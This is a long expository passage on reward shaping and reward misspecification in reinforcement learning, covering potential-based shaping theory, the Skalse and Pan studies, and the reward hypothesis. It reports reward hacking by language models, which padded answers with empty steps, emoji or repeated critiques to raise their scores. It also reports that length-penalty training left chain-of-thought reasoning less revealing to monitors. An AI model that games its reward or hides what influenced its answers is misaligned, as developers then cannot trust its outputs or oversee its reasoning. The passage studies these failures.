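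Suppose the delivery robot can finish in either of two rooms, which earn task rewards of 5 and 6, with no discounting. The designer guesses wrongly and gives the rooms potentials of 3 and 0. The shaped returns are 8 and 6, each minus the potential of the starting point, so the robot learns to deliver to the worse room. If both rooms have a potential of zero, the designer can make the same wrong guess about the corridors leading to them and the robot will still learn to choose the better room.

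If there is only one final state and no discounting, a non-zero potential there does no harm, because every completed trip receives the same amount. This is why the goal in the row of four positions could have a potential of 9. The exception does not hold with discounting, because the leftover depends on how many steps the trip took. Forbes and colleagues credit Grześ (2017) with extending the theory to episodes of finite length.

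A time limit is harder to handle because it can end an episode anywhere. Suppose the robot has 30 steps, its destination is 40 steps away, and the potential rises by 0.5 for each step towards it. The robot can spend the episode heading for the destination, or it can run a 30-step errand that earns a task reward of 2 and brings it back to where it started. The errand's shaping rewards cancel, so its shaped return is 2. Heading for the destination earns 15 in shaping rewards, even though the robot can't get there. The shaped reward favours this useless trip because the episode ends before any negative shaping rewards can offset the 15.

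If running out of time is part of the task, the potential should be zero when the time is up. Both trips then receive the same total from shaping, and the errand is again better by 2. The agent's input also has to include the time left, since the right move may depend on it. If the input includes only the agent's position, the agent can credit the jump in potential at the time limit to the place where it was. This would explain why some of Müller and Kudenko's grid agents kept going back to the spot where they had last run out of time.

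Often, though, engineers impose the limit only to keep training runs short. They can then treat the episode as unfinished, keep the last state's ordinary potential, and let the learning algorithm add its own estimate of the return from that state. In the shaped problem that estimate is already lower by the state's potential, so the added and subtracted potentials cancel, as they would have if the episode had continued.

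The discount factor in the shaping reward must also match the one in the return. Jeon and colleagues used a factor of 1 in the shaping reward for their running robot, and the sum shows what that changed. For a trajectory without end, the shaping rewards now add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The second part is an ordinary reward of (1 − γ)Φ for every state the robot visits, which is 1% of the potential with their γ of 0.99. If the potential is higher when the robot's body is upright, the robot gets a small bonus at every step it stays upright. This bonus may be too small to matter, but it could change which policy is best when two ways of running earn nearly the same task reward.

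The undiscounted version of the theorem assumes that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. Otherwise, two policies might both have infinite returns, which could not be meaningfully compared.

### Changing potentials and potentials for actions

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that this is safe if the shaping reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

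where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t + 1 the time at which it arrives in s′. The sum still telescopes because the amount the agent pays on leaving a state is the amount it received on arriving, apart from the usual discounting. Suppose a state has a potential of 5 when the agent arrives, and an update raises this to 7 before it leaves. Subtracting 7 on departure would charge the agent 2 for its visit, and states whose potential was rising would become places to avoid.

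Wiewiora and two colleagues extended shaping in another direction in 2003, by giving potentials to actions as well as states:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Defining the potential over state-action pairs lets a designer recommend a particular action, which a potential over states cannot do until the agent has tried the action and seen where it leads. But the shaped action value becomes Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the amount subtracted differs between actions. To recover the best policy, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions.

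For example, a designer who favours the delivery robot's direct route might give its first step a potential of 5 and the first step of the wide route a potential of 0. The action values of −10 and −12 then become −15 and −12. A robot that takes the action with the higher shaped value will choose the wide route, although both the task reward and the designer's advice favour the direct one. If the robot adds the potentials back before choosing, the values return to −10 and −12 and it takes the direct route.

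### Can any advice become a potential?

People find it easier to say "reward moves to the right" than to invent a potential function whose differences have that effect. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to convert such advice into a potential function automatically. While the agent learns its ordinary Q-values, it also learns a second table, Φ(s, a), using the advice with its sign reversed as the reward. The shaping reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), which changes as the agent learns Φ.

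Once Φ has settled, it satisfies Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. Rearranging gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice

The agent ends up receiving the advice itself as an extra reward, even though the shaping reward has the form of a difference of potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the best policy would stay the same if Φ started at zero, because the agent would then have nothing to add back before comparing actions.

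Behboudian and colleagues, who included Harutyunyan, found the mistake. At time t, the shaped action values are off by the current potential Φₜ(s, a), so the starting potential Φ₀ corrects them only for the first state and action. The 2015 experiments hadn't revealed the fault because they used only helpful advice, such as rewarding moves right or down in a grid whose goal was at the bottom right.

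Behboudian and colleagues exposed the problem with a grid of four squares. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move, and the discount factor was 0.3. The advice gave 1 for moving away from the goal. The agent failed to settle on the best policy, even when it started with more exploration.

The failure occurs because the agent can earn more by avoiding the goal than by reaching it. From a square next to the goal, stepping in earns 1 and ends the episode. Stepping back also earns 1, from the advice, and the agent can return and do it again two moves later. With a discount factor of 0.3, repeating this is worth 1 + 0.09 + 0.0081 + …, or about 1.10. The agent therefore goes back and forth, much as the bicycle went in circles, even though this discount factor makes it very short-sighted.

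Adding back the current potential restored the best policy but removed the benefit of the method. When the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The method reverses the sign of the advice, so helpful advice makes Φ negative for the recommended moves. As Φ falls, its current value is lower than the values that shaped earlier rewards, so adding it back makes the recommended moves look worse than they should.

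Behboudian and colleagues therefore left the reward alone and used the advice only to influence the agent's choices. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the advice has no influence, so the agent can learn the best policy for R if it has enough training left. PIES found the best policy in the four-square grid despite the bad advice. It also learned faster than an agent without advice in a 20×20 grid and in a pole-balancing task where the advice was good.

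The designer has to choose how fast to fade the advice. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C in the four-square grid and found that 5 worked best for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good won't know which value to use, and risks losing time to bad advice or fading good advice too soon.

### Correcting only the bonuses that would change the choice

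Fading the advice out also removes it in tasks where the agent still needs it late in training. Forbes and colleagues wanted to keep giving a shaping reward indefinitely without changing the best policy. Their method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), separately estimates the return from the task reward and the return from the shaping reward. It changes the shaping reward only when the combined return would rank the actions differently from the task return alone.

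In its ideal form, ADOPS compares an action's combined value, from the task reward and the bonus, with that of the best policy under the task reward. If the action is worse under the task reward but its combined value is at least as high, ADOPS lowers its bonus until the combined value is slightly lower. If the action is among the best under the task reward but its combined value is lower, ADOPS raises its bonus to make up the difference.

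Suppose the delivery robot gets a bonus of 5 for the first step of the wide route and nothing for the direct one. The wide route then totals −12 + 5 = −7 and the direct route −10, so the robot would switch to the wide route. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 2, which keeps the wide route's total just below −10. A bonus of 1.5 would bring that total to −10.5, so ADOPS would leave the bonus unchanged. A potential could never add 1.5 to one route and 0 to the other, since both routes start and end at the same points.

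The ideal form requires the optimal value function, so the practical version uses estimates for the agent's current policy. The proof for this version assumes that these estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve. Early in training the estimates are poor, so the method may correct bonuses that didn't need it.

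Forbes and colleagues tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The shaping reward was random network distillation (RND), a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. An agent trained with RND can develop a habit called "dancing with skulls", in which it keeps seeking dangerous situations because they stay unfamiliar.

An earlier potential-based method by some of the same researchers added the bonuses during the episode and subtracted them all at the last step, as the telescoping sum requires. Discounting shrinks the last step's reward, so the deduction has to be much larger than the bonuses to cancel them. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, it would be nearly 23,000 times their discounted total. Agents trained this way never scored a point in this game, although Forbes and colleagues ran each version only once. Subtracting each bonus one step after it was added worked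 better but still did significantly worse than plain RND.

PIES did well at first, then got worse as its bonus approached zero at the halfway point, and never recovered. The experiment faded out the RND bonus directly, whereas the original PIES uses a separately learned table. All three versions of ADOPS that Forbes and colleagues tried scored significantly higher than PIES. Only one, which left the bonuses uncorrected at the start and phased the correction in, scored significantly higher than plain RND (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). This is fairly weak evidence that ADOPS improves on an uncorrected bonus, because it comes from one game and one of several comparisons. The evidence that the potential-based methods struggle in long episodes is stronger, because the arithmetic of discounting predicts it.

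### Language models that pad their answers

Researchers who train language models to solve mathematics problems have run into a problem similar to the bicycle's loop. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual set-up in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the mathematics problem plus the model's text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The reward normally comes at the end, for example for a correct answer, and the discount factor is usually 1.

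Developers can give earlier feedback by adding a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added such scores to the reward for a correct answer while training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The language model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, some of them just a single word or an emoji.

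In one example, a question about the tenth term of a sequence, steps that looked useful scored 0.93 to 0.98, while empty steps such as "ready" and "nothing" still scored 0.12 to 0.20. The whole response had a return of about 146. In the experiments, a correct answer had a weight of 5, so 25 to 42 empty steps were enough to outweigh it.

The model's reward had no penalty for extra steps, just as the bicycle's had none for riding away from the goal. The bicycle's reward measured progress correctly but ignored lost progress, whereas the process reward model scored whether steps were correct, and a step can be correct without making any progress. A language model also never returns to an earlier state, because its text only gets longer, so the repetition is in what it writes.

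Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so extra steps can never raise the total, though a bad step still lowers it. The other remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total for a solution is the score of its first step, however many steps follow.

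| Reward during training | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and step scores | 11.16% (after the first of five passes through the data) |
| Correct answer and clipped scores | 30.30% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer, clipping and Delta | 31.44% |

The remedies prevented the collapse, but the best combination was less than one percentage point better than rewarding correct answers alone. Gao and colleagues also tested subtracting a fixed penalty for each step and dividing the scores by the number of steps. Both methods could still favour solutions that they had padded by hand over the unpadded versions.

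Like potential-based shaping, Delta uses the difference between consecutive scores, but it subtracts them in the opposite order. A potential-based reward is the new score minus the old one, so the shaping reward the model can still get depends only on the text it has already written. Under Delta, training credits each step with its own score plus the reward for a correct answer. With a weight of 5 on correct answers, a step that scores 0.9 instead of 0.3 makes up for a 12-percentage-point lower chance of a correct answer. Delta limits how much the model can gain from the step scores but doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

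In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame adding up step scores. They instead score a solution by its worst step, so writing more good steps earns no extra reward. On a 7-billion-parameter model, training with summed scores collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average over five benchmarks had dropped to about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. Training with the minimum score stayed stable for over 200 updates and reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from rewarding correct answers alone. It matched that method's accuracy in about 30% as many updates.

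The minimum delayed the problem but did not solve it. When step scores were the only reward, the model eventually wrote irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all, because the process reward model gave these high scores. An unsuitable way of comparing solutions had also taught the model to put everything into one enormous step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites several studies in which models padded their solutions or cut them to very few steps without becoming more accurate.

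Cheng and colleagues got their best result, an average of 53.3, by also rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems. That figure, like the others, comes from the best saved version of the model, so it may overstate how well the method works. Still, a small amount of task reward seems to have been enough to keep the step scores useful.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) has a process reward model check every step but uses only its final verdict on the whole solution as the reward. The model being trained therefore can't increase its reward by adding steps unless they change the verdict. The best version averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known correct answers. However, because the reward arrives only at the end, the method loses the early feedback that step scores were meant to provide.

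The researchers also tried a reward in which 40% of the weight went to the share of steps marked correct. This reward can't grow without limit, but padding a solution with trivial correct steps still increases it slightly. For example, a solution with 3 correct steps out of 4 could add 6 trivial correct steps, raising the share from 75% to 90% and the reward by 0.06.

Other developers have tried to detect repetition directly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques by matching human-written ones. When its reward depended on how many of the human critiques it covered, it wrote far too many. A more balanced measure worked for a while, but later in training the model began repeating identical critiques, and its reward for matching people rose while its reward for the final outcome fell. The developers then instructed the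 system that compared critiques to check for repetition first.

Such checks can miss slightly different forms of repetition. In a run with doubled step scores, Cheng and colleagues saw training collapse within five updates after long, repetitive solutions began to pass as correct. Counting these solutions as wrong helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their detector missed.

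## Why do shaped rewards leave some wanted properties out?

If the delivery robot's potential is minus the number of steps remaining, shaping raises the returns of its two routes from −10 and −12 to 0 and −2, so the direct route's return is still higher by 2. Every step on that route now earns 0, including the two close to the person. The robot gets useful feedback on every move, but that feedback doesn't depend on how close it is to the person.

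A penalty of p for each close step would lower the direct route's return without shaping to −10 − 2p and leave the wide route's at −12, so the robot would switch to the wide route when p is above 1. If p is 1.5, for example, the returns are −13 and −12. Shaping again adds 10 to both, so the wide route stays ahead by 1.

The penalty works because it changes which policy is best, which potential-based shaping cannot do. It therefore changes the specification, even if the designer calls it shaping. The size of the penalty also determines how much time the robot will give up to keep its distance. At 1.5 per close step, it will take two extra steps to do so, but not four.

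The designer can't get the same effect by leaving the specification alone and lowering the potential by 1.5 at the two positions near the person. The robot loses 1.5 when it enters the first of these positions, loses nothing more when it moves to the second, and gets the 1.5 back when it leaves, so the total for the direct route is still 0. Changes to the potential in the middle of a trip always cancel out this way because the shaping rewards form a telescoping sum.

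Some wanted properties need no mention in the reward. Bumping into walls wastes steps, so a robot that learns the direct route also learns to avoid walls. If the wide route took only 10 steps, both routes would earn the same task reward, and the robot might learn either. The robot is least likely to learn properties that reduce the task reward, as the person's comfort does here.

### Omission as indifference

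A designer who leaves people in the corridor out of the reward has in effect set p to zero. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) write in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives everything else no weight. An agent that maximises it may then cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot receives reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for knocking it over, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to list every such accident in advance.

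Amodei and colleagues therefore discuss penalties that would cover unlisted accidents too. The simplest would penalise any difference between the present state of the environment and its initial state, but this would give the robot a reason to stop people from changing anything. A better version would compare the present state with the one that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. Even then, "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

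Another proposal would penalise the robot for having influence over its surroundings. One standard measure of influence, called empowerment, measures in bits how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. To lower its penalty, a robot might also break a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

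I doubt that a general penalty of this kind would protect the person in the corridor, because a few seconds after the robot passes, the corridor looks the same as before. To penalise the close pass, the designer would need a measure that includes how the person felt about it, and would again face the problem of knowing what to list.

### Can a partial reward be safe to maximise?

Even a designer who can't list everything might hope that doing better by a partial reward never means doing worse overall. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is true. They assume there is a true reward, which measures the intended behaviour in full, and compare it with a proxy reward. If J stands for a policy's expected return, the proxy is hackable when there are two policies π and π′ for which

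J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. It may still give equal scores to policies that differ under the true reward, but it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

Suppose the true reward for the delivery robot includes the penalty of 1.5 per close step. The proxy is then hackable, because switching from the wide route to the direct one raises the proxy return from −12 to −10 but lowers the true return from −12 to −13.

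Some omissions are harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). In this example, an omission is safe if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room the proxy includes.

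Wrong weights can also be harmless up to a point. If the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

These examples allow the robot only a few fixed plans. Most learning algorithms search a much larger set, because they adjust the probability of each action gradually. Skalse and colleagues show that on such a set no partial reward is safe in this sense. Their proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum:

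J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × (expected discounted number of times π takes action a in state s)

The visit counts depend on the policy but not on the reward. If a robot tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between two plans, its expected visit counts are the average of the two plans' expected counts. Its expected return is likewise the average of their expected returns, whatever the reward function.

For example, another building might have three routes. The proxy reward is −1 per step, and the true reward subtracts a further 1.5 for each close step.

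| Policy | Steps | Close steps | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Route B | 14 | 4 | −14 | −20 |
| Route C | 20 | 4 | −20 | −26 |
| Toss a coin between A and C | 15 on average | 2 on average | −15 | −18 |

A robot that switches from tossing the coin to always taking route B gains 1 under the proxy and loses 2 under the true reward, even though both rewards rank A above B and B above C.

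The general argument works in the same way. Under an unhackable proxy, some policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. By mixing these two, the robot can reach any point between the worst and best returns. Route B is 60% of the way from worst to best by the proxy, but only 37.5% by the true reward. Any mixture between 37.5% and 60% of the way up, such as the coin toss, has a lower proxy return than B and a higher true return.

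To avoid this, the proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, in which case it is not partial. The only exception is a trivial reward, which gives every policy the same return and so provides no signal to learn from.

The coin-tossing robot has to remember which route it chose, but Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that choose actions from the current state alone. The result holds for any set of policies that includes some policy and all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't avoid the problem.

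For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always some non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, as long as at least two of the policies visit states and actions differently. This covers the set of all deterministic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions. But a designer who knows that an unhackable proxy exists still has to work out which one it is.

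Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every policy's expected return, so the shaped reward is hackable exactly when the task reward is.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a disagreement between any two policies, including ones that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would give no credit for solving climate change, but this matters little because the robot is unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues also stress that hacking is far from guaranteed when a proxy is hackable.

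### What happened as agents became more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early attempt to measure systematically how often a partial reward does harm in practice. They built nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments, trained agents on each proxy, and scored the agents on the true reward. To vary the agents' capability, they changed the number of parameters in the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

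| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic policy | Health cost too small | No |
| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
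| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes, without a sudden change |
| Atari game *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Atari game *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting added | No |

The third traffic case is the closest to the delivery robot, because its proxy also concerns speed. Cars join a highway from a ramp. A trained policy controls the acceleration of some cars, while the rest follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when too close to the car in front. The policy receives the positions and speeds of its own cars and of those just ahead and behind. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy rewards high average speed, which sounds nearly equivalent.

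Agents with small networks learned to merge, slightly slowing highway traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, and since they greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, the average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

For example, suppose 19 cars travelling at 20 metres per second all slow to 18 to let in one car, which also travels at 18. The proxy, average speed, is then 18. If that car stops on the ramp instead and the others stay at 20, the average is higher, at 19 × 20 / 20 = 19. The stationary car lowers the average by the same amount however long its passengers wait.

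The behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, and results from smaller networks would have given a designer little warning. Pan and colleagues call such changes phase transitions, and found them in four of the five cases where the true reward fell.

Checking whether the proxy and true rewards rose and fell together might not have alerted the designer either. Among the cases tested, the two were negatively correlated only in the average-speed case. In other cases, agents gained proxy reward at the expense of true reward even though the correlation was strongly positive. The correlation fell over training but remained high.

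Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. In the Atari game, when the reward put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy return about the same and reduced the true return. In the epidemic simulation, more testing gave the agent better information, but the true reward fell slightly.

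More capable agents sometimes did better on the true reward, which for the Atari agents was the game score. When these agents earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points. The proxy reward left out the score, but surviving happened to raise it.

Whether the insulin result counts as a failure depends on whose judgement defines the true reward. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and at US prices the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the point of view of a patient who can't afford the treatment. Many doctors would probably call the health risk the true reward and the cost a side effect.

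These 2022 results came from small networks in simulators, so the sizes at which behaviour changed are not a guide to present systems. But the mechanism does not depend on those sizes. A weak agent may fail to find the policy that scores highest on the proxy reward, which hides the fault in the reward.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing an agent's choices with those of a trusted policy. They reported results for three detectors on five tasks. Guessing would score 50%, and each detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

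### Shorter answers from language models

Language models are a more recent test case, where the goal is fewer tokens instead of faster arrival. Long reasoning takes time and computing power, so developers add a length term to the reward for a correct answer. Yang and colleagues point out that a discount factor below 1 would have a similar effect without the added term. With γ = 0.9999, for example, a correct answer would be worth about 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.61 after 5,000.

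A length penalty is supposed to change the best policy. If a developer wrote it as a potential that falls with every token and returns to zero when the answer ends, the last token would cancel the whole penalty. The penalty also has to be small enough that solving hard problems is still rewarded. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) warns that too large a coefficient can push the reward for a long, correct answer towards zero. For example, if a correct answer is worth 1, a penalty of 0.0002 per token would reduce the reward for a correct answer of 5,000 tokens to zero.

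Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, examined what else changes when models learn to reason more briefly. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems, using three kinds of length pressure:

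- ThinkPrune cuts off each answer at 3,000 or 4,000 tokens and rewards it if the remaining text gives the correct answer. Answers already within the limit face no pressure to get shorter.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and subtracts α × |target − length| from the reward for a correct answer, so the model also loses reward for being too brief.
- A group length penalty compares several answers to the same problem. Among correct answers, it adds half its weight to the reward for the shortest and subtracts half its weight from the reward for the longest. Wrong answers earn nothing for being short.

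The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the average number of reasoning tokens.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89%, 5,497 tokens | 92%, 4,406 tokens | 92%, 5,050 tokens |
| ThinkPrune | 93%, 1,061 tokens | 91%, 1,781 tokens | 93%, 3,410 tokens |
| Group length penalty | 90%, 893 tokens | 91%, 855 tokens | 90%, 1,467 tokens |
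| L1, target of 512 tokens | 69%, 436 tokens | 68%, 347 tokens | 68%, 1,231 tokens |

The first two methods saved many tokens at almost no cost in mathematical accuracy, although the group penalty cost 2 to 4 percentage points on a test of general knowledge. L1 with the short target lost 20 to 24 points on MATH-500. (The L1 figure for Qwen3-8B comes from only 100 problems.)

None of these rewards measured whether the written reasoning helps people understand the model. To test this, Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked other models to predict the original model's answer to a similar question, with and without seeing its reasoning on the first question. They then calculated what share of the possible improvement in prediction the reasoning provided. This share fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training method. For Olmo3-7B, L1 reduced it from 38.4% to about 21%.

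The models' reasoning became less helpful for predicting their answers mainly because the models became less consistent, so even perfect reasoning would have predicted the answers less well. Before training, Olmo3-7B judged whether patients had diabetes almost entirely by their glucose level. It answered yes for every patient in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it still named glucose as the main risk factor, but it answered yes in only 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range and in about a quarter of samples for those with normal glucose. On this task, the help its reasoning gave in predicting its answers fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

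A second test measured whether a monitor that read only the reasoning could tell that a misleading cue in the prompt had influenced the answer. When the cue was the user's own opinion, shorter reasoning remained nearly as revealing as before. When it was a false claim about what doctors usually diagnose or what colleagues believe, scores for most of the trained models fell only slightly on a scale from 0 to 1. However, L1 with the 512-token target lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models. Some models' reasoning no longer mentioned the cue, while others' presented it as merely confirming the model's own clinical judgement.

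Leaving a property out of the reward did not always damage it. The group length penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% in the prediction tests and slightly increased how much the reasoning helped. In a task about bank customers, L1 made Qwen3-4B more consistent, raising the share of repeated answers that matched its usual answer from about 75% to at least 83%. This is expected when a reward favours neither keeping nor losing a property. The models in the study were too weak for long tasks with hidden objectives, so the results don't show whether monitoring would still work on such tasks.

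### Could a single reward express everything people want?

In all these examples, someone could have written a better reward. But researchers disagree about whether a single reward can express every goal, even when the designer forgets nothing. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.

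In 2021, Silver and colleagues claimed that all the abilities associated with intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward, a view known as "reward is enough". A reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, disputes that the reward can be a single number. This debate is related to the reward hypothesis, but it is about what produces intelligence rather than what a reward can describe.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some goals can't be expressed as a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step and not on what happened earlier. This holds for each of the three kinds of goal it considers: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, the paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward or reports that none exists.

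One of their counterexamples has two states with two actions in each. For the delivery robot, the states could be two doorways, where it can either wait for people or go straight through. Suppose its owner is equally happy if it waits at the first, the second or both, but objects if it waits at neither. If waiting at both gives the same return as waiting only at the first, then what the robot does at the second doorway doesn't affect its return. By the same reasoning, what it does at the first doesn't either. Waiting at neither must then give the same return as the acceptable policies.

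A penalty of 1 for each doorway where the robot doesn't wait would give the four policies returns of 0, −1, −1 and −2. This ranks the unacceptable policy last, but the three acceptable policies are no longer equally good. The designer could instead record in the state whether the robot has already waited, and penalise it only for passing the second doorway without having waited at either one. Whether a reward can express a goal therefore depends partly on what the designer includes in the state.

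Skalse and colleagues counted policy rankings in another environment with two states and two actions. Its four deterministic policies can be ordered in 24 ways, but only 12 of those orders correspond to any reward function.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what a goal must be like for a reward to express it. They define a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward with a suitable discount can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

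- Completeness: of any two options, the goal either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this remains true when each is mixed with the same chance of a third option.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
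- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which may depend on that step but not on the histories.

The first four conditions are the classical ones for expected utility, and they guarantee a number for each complete history. A designer could then define the reward at each step as the change in that number. But this reward might depend on everything that had happened so far, and an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute it. The fifth condition lets the agent calculate the reward from the latest step alone.

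I expect a safety engineer would question the continuity condition. Suppose a robot could deliver a parcel one step early, deliver it on time, or injure someone. Continuity requires some probability of injury, however small, at which the robot should be indifferent between certain on-time delivery and a gamble between early delivery and injury. Someone who rejects every such gamble has a goal that no single reward can express, because under any finite penalty for injury, a small enough chance of it is worth accepting for an earlier delivery.

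Completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be ranked or judged equal, excludes other goals. Bowling and colleagues mention the difficulty of comparing virtues such as justice and mercy, where having no preference isn't the same as being indifferent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that a designer who writes down a reward function gives up any goal whose parts can't be compared or traded against each other.

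Few people dispute the theorem itself. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats it as settling the hypothesis, while *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, concludes that whether the hypothesis holds depends on what one means by goals and purposes. People who doubt that one number is enough can accept the theorem and reject one of its conditions.

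Designers can also use a reward with several components. Miura (2023) showed in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that such a reward can characterise any set of acceptable deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. This would cover the robot at the two doorways, but the designer still has to know which policies are acceptable.

### What nobody wrote down

In most of the failures described here, a reward could have expressed the properties that were left out. According to Skalse and colleagues, a designer can in principle always find a reward that makes a desired behaviour optimal. A penalty of 1.5 per close step is enough to send the delivery robot along the wide route. Pan and colleagues could measure how far each agent fell short only because they had written the true reward as a number. The epidemic agent ignored political cost because they had deliberately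 left that term out of the proxy.

More expressive rewards therefore don't prevent omissions. A designer who thinks only of promptness could use a reward with ten components, or one that depends on the whole history of the trip, and still include nothing about the person in the corridor.

Naming a property isn't always enough, because the designer also has to decide how much weight to give it. Abel and colleagues cite Littman and colleagues on how hard it is to assign a number to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. In one of the traffic experiments, the proxy included a penalty for changing lanes, but the penalty was too small and the true reward still fell sharply. The delivery robot has the same problem if its designer remembers the person but sets the penalty at 0.5 per close step. The direct route then scores −11 and the wide one −12, so the robot still passes close to the person.

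## What do hand-built driving rewards turn out to prefer?

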